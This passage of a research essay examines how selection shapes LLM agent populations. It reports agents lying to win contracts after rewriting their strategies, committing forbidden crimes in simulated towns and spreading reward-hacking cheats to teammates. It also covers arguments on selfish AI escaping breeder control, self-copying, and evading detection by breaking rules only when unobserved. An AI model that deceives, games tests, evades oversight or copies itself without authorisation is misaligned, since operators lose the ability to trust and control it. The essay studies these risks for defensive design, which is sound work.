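Besides the public goods game, the users' assistants played two others. In the collective-risk game, each player can give up 1 unit, and everyone receives 2 if at least half of the group does so. In the common-pool game, players harvest a shared stock, and a restrained player takes half as much as a greedy one. The stock recovers fully if everyone shows restraint, but it is permanently destroyed if everyone is greedy for even one round.

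The table shows averages for the last 100 of 2,000 generations, over 100 runs. Welfare is on a scale from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%).

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

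Large groups did badly in all three games. Their score in the collective-risk game, 23%, was slightly higher than in the other two, but a group of 64 scores about the same (24%) if nobody ever contributes. The worst outcome in that game is falling one contributor short, because 31 players then give up their unit for nothing.

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection. If half of all users are Collective, one in 16 random groups of four contains only Collective users, while a group of 64 practically never does. But the better results can't depend on a few lucky groupings, because they hardly changed when the researchers had each user play 16 games per generation instead of 4, which averages out most of the luck. Collective users in small groups must have earned enough on average. One possible reason is that many strategies respond to how many others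 cooperated, and a single player influences that number far more in a group of four.

Small groups helped Collective users least in the collective-risk game, because these users' strategies contributed more than the group needed. Once enough players contribute, an agent that withholds its contribution earns an extra unit without risking the benefit, and other users then copy it.

The instruction was also a poor guide to behaviour, so an assessor who tracked only instructions would have misread what was happening. When the researchers made users more sensitive to payoffs in the common-pool game with groups of four, the share of Collective users fell from 56% to 12%, yet welfare rose from 91% to 94%. Gemini's Selfish strategies had spread to 87% of users, and in small groups these strategies preserve the stock well. The researchers had also used four words for each attitude, and in the common-pool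 game the word "collective" produced strategies closer to the Selfish ones than to those from "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial".

A developer can check for problems before release by mixing a model's Collective and Selfish strategies in different proportions and measuring welfare, without simulating evolution. In the public goods game, welfare among GPT's strategies collapsed once the Collective share fell to around 40%, and was close to the worst possible with a Selfish majority. Gemini's strategies did reasonably well even when all of them were Selfish.

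In this simplified simulation, agents were anonymous, couldn't communicate and had only two possible moves, and users cared only about payoffs. Willis and colleagues present the results as a sign of risk and don't predict how fast a real population would change. The results also conflict with *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, where cooperation survived selection among 12 agents that played in pairs. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative model there, but in Willis and colleagues' groups of 64 its Selfish strategies spread to 65% of users in the public goods game and 80% in the collective-risk game. The conflict is unresolved, and the two studies differ in population size, copying rule and game, so a designer shouldn't assume that a model that cooperates in pairs will also cooperate in large groups.

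### What real users reward

Real users care about more than payoffs, and they may reward sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) finds that people trust and prefer chatbots that validate them unconditionally, even though such chatbots can harm their judgement. If so, users select for a trait that harms the people around them as well as themselves.

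Later experiments give different estimates of how strong this preference is. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

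In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found no demand for extra sycophancy. Their 1,500 participants worked through decisions about money, fairness and forecasting, some with an ordinary chatbot and some with one told to be more sycophantic. Afterwards they could choose to use the same chatbot again, and for some of them the choice took effect. About 65% wanted the same chatbot, and extra sycophancy lowered this share by 1.5 percentage points, which was only marginally significant. Conlon and Schwardmann also found no rise in sycophancy since 2024 among 102 other models.

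These findings are compatible. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial view than against it. People may like some flattery and already be getting about as much as they want. The topics also differed, and people may want more sympathy about their own lives than about an investment problem. To find out whether selection favors more flattery, researchers can run the invasion test with today's chatbots as the residents and see whether a slightly more flattering version wins users from them.

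Users' choices can also affect the next model when they are used as training data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three datasets in which people compared answers. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing was the right response. The pressure towards agreement varied with the dataset and the subject, so a developer has to measure it in the data they plan to use.

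### What real buyers reward

Sales data can show what a market rewards in practice. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models and can switch by changing one line of text. They estimated how a model's share of usage varies with its characteristics, comparing models from the same company and allowing for changes from week to week. Holding the other characteristics constant, their estimates imply:

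| Difference between two models | Associated difference in usage |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation more capable | About 15 times as much |
| Twice the price per token | About 38% less |
| Twice the speed | About 12% more |
| A reasoning model | About 86% less |

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and buyers pay for those tokens, which Zhang and colleagues think explains the large penalty. The arithmetic token market has the same pressure, but here buyers also reward capability. By these estimates, a reasoning model offsets the penalty if its working makes it about 0.7 standard deviations more capable.

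How much buyers reward capability depends on what they use the model for. In programming, where a bad answer tends to break something, models one standard deviation more capable get about 20 times the usage. In trivia, the estimated difference is less than twofold, and there may be none. A designer should therefore expect weaker selection for accuracy where nobody notices mistakes.

In the same data, a leading model loses half of its share of revenue within about 12 weeks, mostly to newer models from competitors. In programming, its share of usage halves in nine weeks. A yearly review of what customers select for would therefore come several product generations too late.

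These figures describe associations, and the price estimate may be too small if expensive models have advantages that the data don't capture. OpenRouter's customers also switch more easily than most. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that users can't easily move their chat history between companies. This is one of the obstacles to switching that Willis and colleagues' simulation leaves out, and such obstacles slow selection but don't stop it.

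The estimates don't cover honesty, cooperation or effects on third parties. A designer could add cooperation by testing every model in the same way and including the score as another characteristic. If cooperative models sold as well as otherwise similar rivals, the market wouldn't be selecting on cooperation directly. Cooperation could still decline if cooperative models tended to have higher prices or slower answers.

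### Running the checks on a product

Suppose a firm runs customer service agents and keeps the prompts with the lowest cost per conversation and the highest customer ratings. It worries about agents that please customers by making promises that other departments have to pay for.

The firm first lists everything that affects whether a prompt survives, including cost, ratings, and less official influences such as a manager's dislike of long transcripts. Alongside this, it lists what it cares about but nobody puts a price on, in this case the cost of the promises.

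It then has its usual model rewrite the starting prompt a few hundred times, without selecting among the results, and runs every version on the same test conversations. If the versions with higher ratings also make more expensive promises, selecting for ratings will probably increase such promises. The firm should repeat this for each model it might use, since El and Zou's two models moved in opposite directions on one measure.

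Finally, the firm lets one set of populations evolve under its real copying rule and another under random copying, with the same number of replacements. It should compare population averages from many separate runs, because agents within a run descend from the same few founders. A thousand agents from one run are therefore much weaker evidence than they appear, and even ten runs weren't enough to show whether the 29-point rise in the arithmetic control was real. If promises rise only under the real copying rule, the firm has to change what it rewards. If they rise equally in both, the rewriting is the cause, and a different rewriting instruction may be enough to fix it.

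## Deciding how much autonomy to give, including over copying

The firm in that example decides what its agents may do, sets the terms on which a model rewrites their prompts, and chooses which prompts to keep. It could hand any of these decisions to the agents. Each handover would save work and affect selection differently.

An agent with autonomy over actions chooses what to do from a range that the designer sets. Selection can act only on differences that affect what agents do, so a wider range exposes more differences between variants to selection. For example, agents with two different customer service prompts may behave identically when they can only answer questions, but very differently once they can issue refunds.

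An agent with autonomy over its instructions can edit its own prompt, memory or tools. The designer then no longer controls where new variants come from. If copies inherit the edits, an agent can pass on what it has learned, so useful and harmful changes both spread faster.

An agent with autonomy over copying influences which agents multiply. It may start copies directly, vote on creating new agents, or persuade the person who decides. The designer then controls less of the selection, sometimes without anyone having agreed to this, as when an agent's flattery makes a manager reluctant to delete it.

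A designer can grant different kinds of autonomy separately. The agents in the arithmetic market could not control their prompts or copying, and could only answer the question they were given. Other experiments have given agents much more freedom.

### Freedom to act

In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) put 16 Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents on a grid with patches of food. Each turn, an agent could gather, move, trade, rest, train, or attack another agent in the same cell. Agents used up a fixed amount of food every turn and died if they ran out. The prompt gave no advice on strategy. Attacks made up 9–14% of all actions, even when agents used only a moderate amount of food per turn.

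In another version, eight "providers" could propose reproduction and eight "choosers" could accept or refuse. Here is the one run of that version beside a survival run with the same food cost:

| | Survival only | With reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 9 × 9 | 7 × 7 |
| Turns | 60 | 40 |
| Attacks | 76 | 0 |
| Completed trades | 11 | 6 |
| Alive at the end | 3 of 16 | 12 of 19, including offspring |

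Seven of the 19 agents in the second version died, presumably of hunger since nobody attacked, although Pasichnyk describes it as one where all agents survive but not all reproduce. The shorter run doesn't explain the lack of attacks, because at the survival run's rate there would have been about 50 in 40 turns. The smaller grid doesn't explain it either, since agents should meet more often there. But the second version also let agents send messages, and its prompt had to describe a different set of actions. With a single run, we can't tell whether the prospect of reproducing, the messages or the new prompt made the difference.

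The choice of model probably also matters. Pasichnyk cites earlier work in which GPT-4o and Gemini agents in a similar world attacked more than 80% of the time when resources were scarce. Neither version shows what selection would favour, because offspring inherited attributes such as strength and speed but no strategy. The choosers had some control over copying and could have refused aggressive partners, but no agent attacked, so they had no aggressive partners to refuse.

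Pasichnyk mainly argues that moderate hardship encourages cooperation. Agents completed 29 trades at a food cost of 5, compared with 11 or 12 at a cost of 2 and 8 at a cost of 7. At a cost of 7, though, the game lasted only 20 turns. Agents made 0.48 trades per turn at a cost of 5 and 0.40 at a cost of 7, so most of the drop from 29 trades to 8 comes from agents dying sooner.

A larger experiment kept the rules fixed and changed the model. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, ran five simulated towns for 15 days each, with ten agents per town and more than 120 tools. The tools included punching, stealing and arson. The town's constitution, the agents' prompts and the descriptions of the tools all prohibited using them in this way. The crime counts below come from Fortune (2026) for Grok and Gizmodo for Gemini:

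| Model running the agents | Alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10, all dead within four days | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | Few |
| A mixture of all four | 3 of 10 | Rose quickly, then levelled off |

Towns with less crime did not always have more survivors. Gemini's town had the most crime, but none of its agents died. GPT-5-mini's agents committed few crimes but failed to coordinate, and all of them died. An assessor who counted only crimes would have rated GPT-5-mini's town among the best.

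The choice of model explains the agents' behavior better than time alone, at least under this prompt. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports the makers' explanation that the agents had ample time to evolve distinct personalities. But Claude's agents had the full 15 days and committed no crimes, while Grok's destroyed their town in four days. Nor did the agents evolve in the sense used here, since nobody copied them. Akkil and colleagues report one representative run per town, but say that repeated runs followed the same broad pattern. They also found that agents running on the same model behaved differently in the mixed town, so a designer can't assume that a model will behave as well among agents running on other models as among its own copies.

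The platform also limited agents in two ways. Its software allowed voting only at the town hall, which agents could not get around by reasoning. Only written rules prohibited theft and arson, and the tools for both still worked. This suited an experiment on whether agents obey rules, but a designer who just wants to prevent arson should remove the tool.

### Freedom to rewrite instructions

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, let agents revise their own instructions after competing for a contract. Each of 50 scenarios had two bidders and a client, all of them LLM agents. The bidders had private profiles giving their true skills, costs and timelines, and the client could see only what they said. After a session, one bidder learned whether it had won, reflected on why, and rewrote its strategy. Another model then compared every statement with the profiles. These are the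 results before and after the rewrite, under a prompt that did not mention deception:

| Model | Contracts won | Sessions with a false claim | Turns with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 64% → 78% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 52% → 68% |
| Grok-4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 36% → 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 54% → 70% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 44% → 56% |
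| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 40% → 60% |

The effect was in the same direction for all six models. Rewriting spread the false claims over more of the conversation, but it did not create the deception, because every model was already making false claims in at least 84% of sessions.

The set-up encouraged this. In one scenario, a client wanted a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needed 21 days and the other needed $6,500, so neither could honestly promise to meet both requirements. The client's prompt included an instruction to consider whether each bidder had promised to meet the requirements, but nobody checked the promises. The bidders' prompt stated that the client couldn't see their profiles. Agents that had to deliver the website might well have learned something different.

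The size of the increase in wins is also hard to interpret. The "before" figures match those from contests in which each bidder made a single proposal. In GPT-5's single-proposal contests, the two bidders won 6% and 4% of the time, although the client was supposed to name a winner every time.

Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, but they did not test this. Each agent rewrote its instructions once, and no agent was copied or faced a rare honest variant. As Pilgrim and colleagues point out, the change happened within individual agents, not through selection in a population. The experiment also lacked a control for the effect of rewriting itself. Telling some agents at random that they had won or lost would show whether they were learning from the market or drifting towards bolder sales talk.

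Instructing agents to be honest had a mixed effect. In a smaller test with three models and ten scenarios, Ying and colleagues told some agents before rewriting not to lie, because "being caught will ruin your reputation". Gemini then won every contract, and only about 40% of its turns contained a falsehood, compared with 82% when it rewrote freely. Yet Gemini and Kimi made more false claims per session, 5.3 to 5.4 compared with about 3.7. Ying and colleagues interpret the increase as extra rhetorical effort, but they define the measure as a count of false claims, so the agents seem to have packed more falsehoods into fewer turns. The agents' standing prompt still permitted lying, which makes this a weak test of honesty instructions.

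The most worrying result for a designer is that deceptive strategies transferred well to new scenarios. Agents revised their strategies in one scenario and then used them in nine others. Gemini and Qwen won every new contract when encouraged to deceive, while Qwen won 67% when encouraged to be honest. Agents that hadn't revised their strategies won 11–22%. If an operator copied whichever instructions worked in the most scenarios, deceptive ones would have had the advantage in this arena.

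### Does competition favour selfish agents?

How much influence agents can safely have over copying depends on what behaviour selection would then favour. Hendrycks (2023) is pessimistic about this in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He argues that natural selection may come to dominate AI development, because competition between companies and between countries weakens safety measures, and that selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, whether or not an agent intends it.

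Hendrycks imagines companies giving agents goals and constraints on how to pursue them. One company tells its agent not to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has all the first agent's options and some extra ones, so it tends to perform better and spread. Companies that insist on close oversight fall behind. Eventually AI systems design their own successors, and people lose their influence over what those successors are like.

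Whether the weaker constraint wins depends on how often someone notices. Suppose an agent scores s by following the rules and s + g by breaking one. The operator catches a breach with probability d and then refuses to copy the agent. Breaking the rule pays only if

(1 − d)(s + g) > s, or d < g/(s + g)

If breaking the rule raises the score by 10%, the operator only has to catch one breach in eleven to cancel the advantage. But d is the share of actual breaches that the operator catches, so an agent that breaks rules only when it is unlikely to be observed can keep d very low, however often the operator inspects it.

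Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, dispute the second premise. Hendrycks relies on Lewontin's conditions, which apply both to blind selection in the wild and to selection by a dog breeder. But blind selection made wild animals selfish, while breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and by that definition AI systems have so far been domesticated. They accept that a domesticated population isn't necessarily safe, because some breeders want fighting dogs and some armies will want lethal AI. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems competing and reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

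The dog analogy works when the breeder can see the trait and cares about it. The token market met neither condition. Its designers controlled all copying, but accuracy still collapsed because it was correlated with something they charged for. Human control over copying therefore isn't enough to guarantee docility. Someone must also test for docility and refuse to copy the agents that fail.

One objection is that a clever agent could pretend to be docile during testing. Boudry and Friederich reply that an agent would need to be selfish already to have a reason to do this, so the objection is circular. They add that a Darwinian version would need selfishness to build up over many generations without the designers responding. Their reply works against agents that plan ahead, but less well against deception produced by selection, which usually needs no plan. If an operator rejects every agent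 it catches lying, the remaining agents include the honest ones and those whose lies were hardest to spot. Repeating the test can therefore favour better-hidden lies, even if no agent wants to survive.

### Can breeders keep control?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish breeder scenarios, where people control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, where they don't. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, equates these with domesticated and feral populations. They disagree about how safe breeding is.

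Developers breed AI systems for intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that this could make the systems better at deceiving people and escaping their control, even while people still choose every parent. Farmers didn't face this problem when they bred animals for traits such as milk yield, which didn't help the animals escape. The summary also warns that manipulation doesn't require great intelligence, since the rabies virus manipulates mammals without any.

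The summary supports this argument about correlated traits by analogy, not measurement. Designers can test for the correlation in their own agents, as they can with accuracy and token use, by checking whether more capable variants obey a stop order less reliably. If so, selecting for capability alone will probably weaken control. Otherwise, the analogy with farm animals holds for that population, at least until the agents become capable enough to recognise the test.

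Second, even if capable agents are obedient, selection will strongly favour whatever helps agents evade control over their reproduction unless that control is perfect, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. The speed depends on how fast generations pass. Suppose one agent in a thousand has a trait that gains it one unauthorised copy for every hundred authorised ones. Agents with the trait will make up half of the population after about 690 generations, which takes 13 years if the population turns over weekly but only a month if it turns over hourly. An operator who finds and deletes the extra copies before they multiply removes the advantage.

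Müller and colleagues therefore want central human control of reproduction to be "absolute and complete". Boudry argued in a commentary in the same journal, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, that they overstate how close we are to a dangerous Darwinian regime. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in July with *Reply to Boudry*, and Boudry continued the argument in *What Does AI Want?*

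Müller and colleagues say that as AI systems grow more complex, people will be able to judge them only by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to rule out. Boudry replies that breeders always worked this way and knew nothing about dogs' genes. That's true, but a breeder's mistake affects one litter, while an operator can copy a faulty agent thousands of times in a day. An agent that passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as about 3 in 10,000 (the upper limit at 95% confidence). At that rate, a thousand copies handling 100 conversations a day each would fail about 30 times a day in total.

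They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues argue that it gives AI systems leverage over people, which could help them gain the ability to replicate. Boudry says that apparent deception in a language model serves no interest of the model's own, because a deployed model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. This is reasonable for a single model that nobody retrains or copies according to its results, but in a population where an operator copies the agents that win the most contracts, an agent's spread depends on whether clients believe its false claims. The agent doesn't need to know that it is deceiving anyone, just as the moth in Boudry's own example doesn't know that its wing markings are deceptive.

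Müller and colleagues cite two experiments to show how soon the danger might arrive. AI systems copied themselves in both, without explicit prompting in one and by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers in the other. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this behaviour. Copying alone also doesn't meet Lewontin's conditions for selection. But self-copying removes the breeder, so given these experiments, Boudry's reassurance depends on how well people contain such systems.

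Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective protection against serious harm. Boudry objects that people applying this principle tend to ignore the benefits of the technology they restrict, and gives opposition to nuclear power as an example. The objection is stronger against restrictions on AI in general than against restrictions on self-copying, which few useful products need. Boudry does support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

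Despite their disagreements, all these authors think it is dangerous for AI systems to control their own reproduction. Central control over everyone's agents would be hard because developers already download and adapt models from public sites, but a firm can control the copying of its own agents.

### Choosing the limit at each level

| The agents decide | What the designer gains | What the designer loses | Sign that it is too much |
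|---|---|---|---|
| Their actions | Agents can handle cases nobody foresaw | Confidence that tests cover what agents will do | Agents use tools in ways that written rules forbid |
| Their instructions | Agents improve without waiting for staff | Knowledge of which variant is running | Results improve while independent checks find more false claims |
| Which agents are copied | The population adapts to demand by itself | The choice of what spreads | Copies appear that nobody authorised |

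The safest way to expand the actions agents can take is to start with a short list of tools and add one at a time. The designer should repeat the tests whenever the model changes, and include agents running on other companies' models in them. Where a single misuse would be serious, such as moving money or deleting records, the designer should enforce the limit in the software as well as in the prompt.

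If agents may edit their own instructions, the operator should keep every version and be able to restore an earlier one. Agents' reports about themselves cannot replace an outside check. Ying and colleagues asked agents whether they had deceived the client. Agents that had been free to rewrite their strategies as they liked admitted every deception, but after encouragement to deceive, Gemini admitted only 67% and Qwen 70%. A confession rate measured before a rewrite may therefore not hold afterwards.

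Combining these freedoms creates a risk that none of them has alone. Rana and Singh propose checking a system for five properties: agents can start new instances, their changes persist and pass to others, something generates variation, something rewards some variants over others, and agents have access to outside tools or computers. A system with all five could evolve without anyone directing it. The designer can often prevent this easily. If every new copy starts from the approved prompt and an empty memory, agents can revise their own instructions without passing the changes on. Agents then share less of what they learn, but staff can review useful edits and add them to the approved prompt.

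Autonomy over copying needs the strictest limit. Agents can reasonably ask for more copies when demand rises, as long as a separate system that they can't modify approves the request and they don't choose which variant gets copied. Rana and Singh would prohibit agents from deploying themselves unsupervised or acquiring cloud computing on their own. They would also require developers to record each variant's ancestry, test in advance whether it shuts down when told to, and sign it so that they can revoke it.

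In Emergence World, agents could create new members if 70% of those voting agreed. No town gained a member in 15 days. The mixed town passed a proposal for an agent called Lux and published a welcome letter, but Lux never appeared on the list of residents. An operator needs to look for the opposite mismatch, an agent that is running but not on the list. It can check for this automatically by comparing the agents using its computers and accounts with those it has approved. If it finds an extra agent, it should suspend copying until it knows where that agent came from.

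## Deciding who meets whom and what they can tell each other

An operator who controls which agents get copied must also decide which agents interact and what they can tell each other. In most of the calculations so far, any agent could meet any other. A scheduler can instead give each agent a few fixed partners, and this alone can protect cooperators that have no memory and can't recognise each other. The operator has to decide separately what messages to allow, because a channel that lets agents share useful information also lets them lie to each other and spread ways of cheating.

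### How clusters of cooperators survive

*A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) models agents on a fixed network, each with k neighbours. A cooperator loses c for every neighbour, and each of those neighbours gains b. A defector loses nothing but still gains b from each neighbouring cooperator. At each step, the program removes one agent at random and replaces it with a copy of one of its neighbours. Neighbours with larger net gains are more likely to be copied.

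The simplest network is a ring, where k = 2. Suppose the sales agents from the Hamilton's rule example sit in a ring and a cooperator passes a lead to both neighbours, at a cost of 2 and a benefit of 5 each time. Cooperators occupy one long stretch of the ring and defectors occupy the rest. The border between them can move only when an agent next to it disappears:

| Agent removed | Cooperator competing for the gap earns | Defector competing for the gap earns |
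|---|---|---|
| Defector at the border | 5 − 4 = 1 | 0 |
| Cooperator at the border | 10 − 4 = 6 | 5 |

The cooperator earns 1 more in both cases, so the cluster tends to grow. A defector at the border earns well by exploiting the cooperator beside it. But when that cooperator disappears, the defector and the next cooperator in the cluster, whose neighbors are both cooperators, compete to fill the gap.

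On a ring the gap in earnings is always b − 2c. For larger k, Ohtsuki and colleagues used an approximation and found that a cooperator competing for a gap has, on average, one more cooperating neighbour than the defector it competes with. It therefore gains an extra b but pays c for all k of its neighbours. Selection favours cooperation if

b/c > k

The sales agents have b/c = 2.5, which is enough on a ring but not on a grid where everyone has four neighbours. On the grid, a lead would have to be worth more than 8 to its recipient, and with ten neighbours more than 20. Ohtsuki and colleagues point out the similarity to Hamilton's rule, with 1/k in place of relatedness.

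The usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs don't split into a fixed cost and benefit, but the same comparison works on a ring. When the gap is on the defectors' side, the cooperator has earned 3 and the defector 2. When it is on the cooperators' side, both have earned 6. A cluster of three or more cooperators therefore tends to grow, even though defecting always gives a higher payoff in each game and the agents remember nothing.

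The rule assumes that the population is much larger than k and that selection is weak, so the game has only a small effect on fitness. Selection "favours" cooperation here only in the sense that a lone cooperator is more likely to take over than a variant with no advantage. In a population of 100, any chance above 1% is enough. In simulations with 100 and 500 agents, b/c had to be somewhat higher than k, especially when agents had many neighbours on average and some had far more than others.

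The result also depends heavily on how copying works:

| Copying rule | Condition for selection to favour cooperation |
|---|---|
| Remove a random agent, then let its neighbours compete for the gap | b/c > k |
| Pick a random agent, which keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour, depending on payoffs | b/c > k + 2 |
| Pick a successful agent and copy it over a random neighbour | None: selection always favours defectors |

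The first and last rules differ only in the order of removal and copying. Under the last rule, a cooperator and a defector at the border compete directly to replace each other, and the defector always earns more. An operator who overwrites random neighbours with copies of successful agents therefore loses all the protection the network could have given.

Copying also has to stay local. In the model, the same links determine who interacts and who can replace whom. If the operator fills gaps with copies of agents from anywhere in the firm, some defectors will end up in the middle of a cluster of cooperators. In the sales ring, a defector in that position would earn 10.

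In most real networks, agents differ in how many links they have or in how much each link matters. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, account for links of different strengths by replacing k, the number of neighbours, with an "effective degree". An agent with fifty contacts that does nearly all its business with three of them should therefore count as having few neighbours. Peña, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs*, find that networks also help cooperation in many games played by groups instead of pairs.

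Evidence from people is less encouraging. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which people played the prisoner's dilemma on different networks. Cooperation settled at similar levels on all of them, although theory had predicted more on networks where some players had many more links than others. The theory assumes that players copy neighbours who earn more. People may not do this, and LLM agents that reason about each move may not either. The rule is most likely to hold where the operator's software does the copying.

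Letting agents choose their own partners can also help, because a cooperator can then drop a partner that exploits it. *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* studies populations that can do this. But defectors can change partners too, so free choice works best alongside records of past conduct.

### When signals are honest

Agents with few partners may still need information from others, and an agent that has found something valuable may benefit from withholding it. Researchers in Lausanne studied this conflict in robots that evolved their own signals.

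In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) simulated colonies of ten robots in an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both glowed red, and robots could tell them apart only from close up. Robots gained points for time spent at the food and lost points for time at the poison. Each robot could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. Using the light did not itself reduce a robot's score, but attracting others to the food did, because only eight robots could feed at once and they sometimes pushed each other away.

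The colonies consisted of either clones or unrelated robots, and the program copied either the best individuals or members of the best colonies. Each combination had 100 colonies, 500 generations and 20 runs. The robots began with random neural networks, so the blue light meant nothing at first. The researchers compared each combination with colonies whose lights they had disabled:

| Colonies | Copied | Signals that evolved | Effect of lights on performance |
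|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Best colonies | Honest, near the food in 12 runs and near the poison in 8 | Better |
| Clones | Best individuals | Honest, but with weak warnings about poison | Better |
| Unrelated | Best colonies | Honest, but with weak warnings about poison | Better |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Deceptive, with light away from the food | Worse |

Either relatedness or selection of whole colonies was enough to keep signals honest, but the two were not equally good for foraging. With the lights disabled, copying the best colonies of unrelated robots produced the weakest foragers of the four combinations, much as it had in the experiment with small and large tokens.

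In the last combination, robots kept approaching blue light even though it misled them. Floreano and colleagues suggest that this attraction evolved because robots gathered at the food, so even random flashing was brightest there, and selection favoured robots that approached it. Robots could then reduce the crowd at the food by shining their light elsewhere. The attraction to blue light weakened over the last 200 generations, which is consistent with robots slowly adapting to the deception.

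Populations with honest signals could also get stuck with the less effective of two systems. Among clones with colony selection, those that signalled near the food scored 260 on average and those that signalled near the poison scored 197. But none of these populations switched systems in the last 200 generations. A robot that changed only its signal, or only its response, would have ruined communication with the rest. Four populations in the other two combinations that produced honest signals did switch from poison to food signals, probably because their poison signals were so weak that abandoning them did little harm. A designer can avoid this problem by specifying what messages mean instead of leaving agents to develop a convention.

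### Why concealment was never complete

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, looked more closely at unrelated robots under individual selection. They first forced the robots to flash at random. As more robots learned to stay at the food, the light became a steadily better guide to where the food was, and robots increasingly followed it. The robots revealed the location inadvertently, by being there.

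When the flashing could evolve, the light's value as a guide peaked at generation 16 and then fell sharply until about generation 46, as robots near the food flashed less. It never fell to zero. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never flashed near the food, but 11.2% flashed there more than half the time.

Concealment stalled because its advantage shrank as it spread. As the light became less informative, fewer robots followed it, so a robot that still flashed near the food attracted fewer competitors and lost less. New mutations then restored some flashing as fast as selection removed it. When the researchers cut the mutation rate to a hundredth, flashing near the food fell by a third, but the light remained just as informative because more robots were at the food.

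The 2007 paper treats light away from the food as a false signal, while the 2009 paper treats darkness near the food as hidden information. The same behaviour can both signal falsely and hide information. Anyone assessing software agents should therefore check what the agents leave out as well as whether their statements are true. If only the highest earners are copied, an agent that has found a good supplier has a reason to keep quiet about it, even if it never lies.

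A third experiment measured how reliability changes with relatedness. Mitri, Floreano and Keller, in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, used groups of eight with the same five levels of relatedness as the test of Hamilton's rule, and always copied the best individuals. They divided a robot's view into quarters, ranked these by how much blue light each contained, and recorded how often the food lay in the brightest quarter, the second brightest and so on. If w₁ to w₄ are those four frequencies, then

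reliability = 1 − H ÷ ln 4, where H = −(w₁ ln w₁ + w₂ ln w₂ + w₃ ln w₃ + w₄ ln w₄)

H measures uncertainty. If the food is equally likely to be in any quarter, H is ln 4 and reliability is 0. If it is always in the brightest quarter, reliability is 1. If it is in the brightest quarter 70% of the time and in each of the others 10% of the time, reliability is about 0.32.

Signals were more reliable when robots were more closely related, and groups with more reliable signals performed better. Unrelated robots did worse than robots that couldn't see the light. Performance rose until relatedness reached 0.75 and was no better among clones, so a group can include a member that isn't a clone without losing the benefit of honest signals.

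How often robots signalled was a poor guide to how reliable their signals were. Populations that signalled more performed better when the robots were clones but worse when they were unrelated. Counting messages between software agents could mislead an operator in the same way. The operator would learn more by checking a sample of messages against the facts, as Ying and colleagues did with their bidders.

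Unlike the robots, LLM agents already share a language, so they don't need generations of selection to communicate, but the conflict of interest remains.

### Cheating that passes between teammates

Honest communication can still do harm. If one agent finds a way to cheat a test and shows its teammates, the information is accurate and useful to them, but it is a problem for the operator, who wanted them to do the work.

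*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Their instructions told them not to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

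Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of everyone's submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected by an automatic check. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These teams produced their own cheats, so one possible explanation is that some problems simply tempted everyone. Later experiments ruled this out by placing cheats in the record deliberately:

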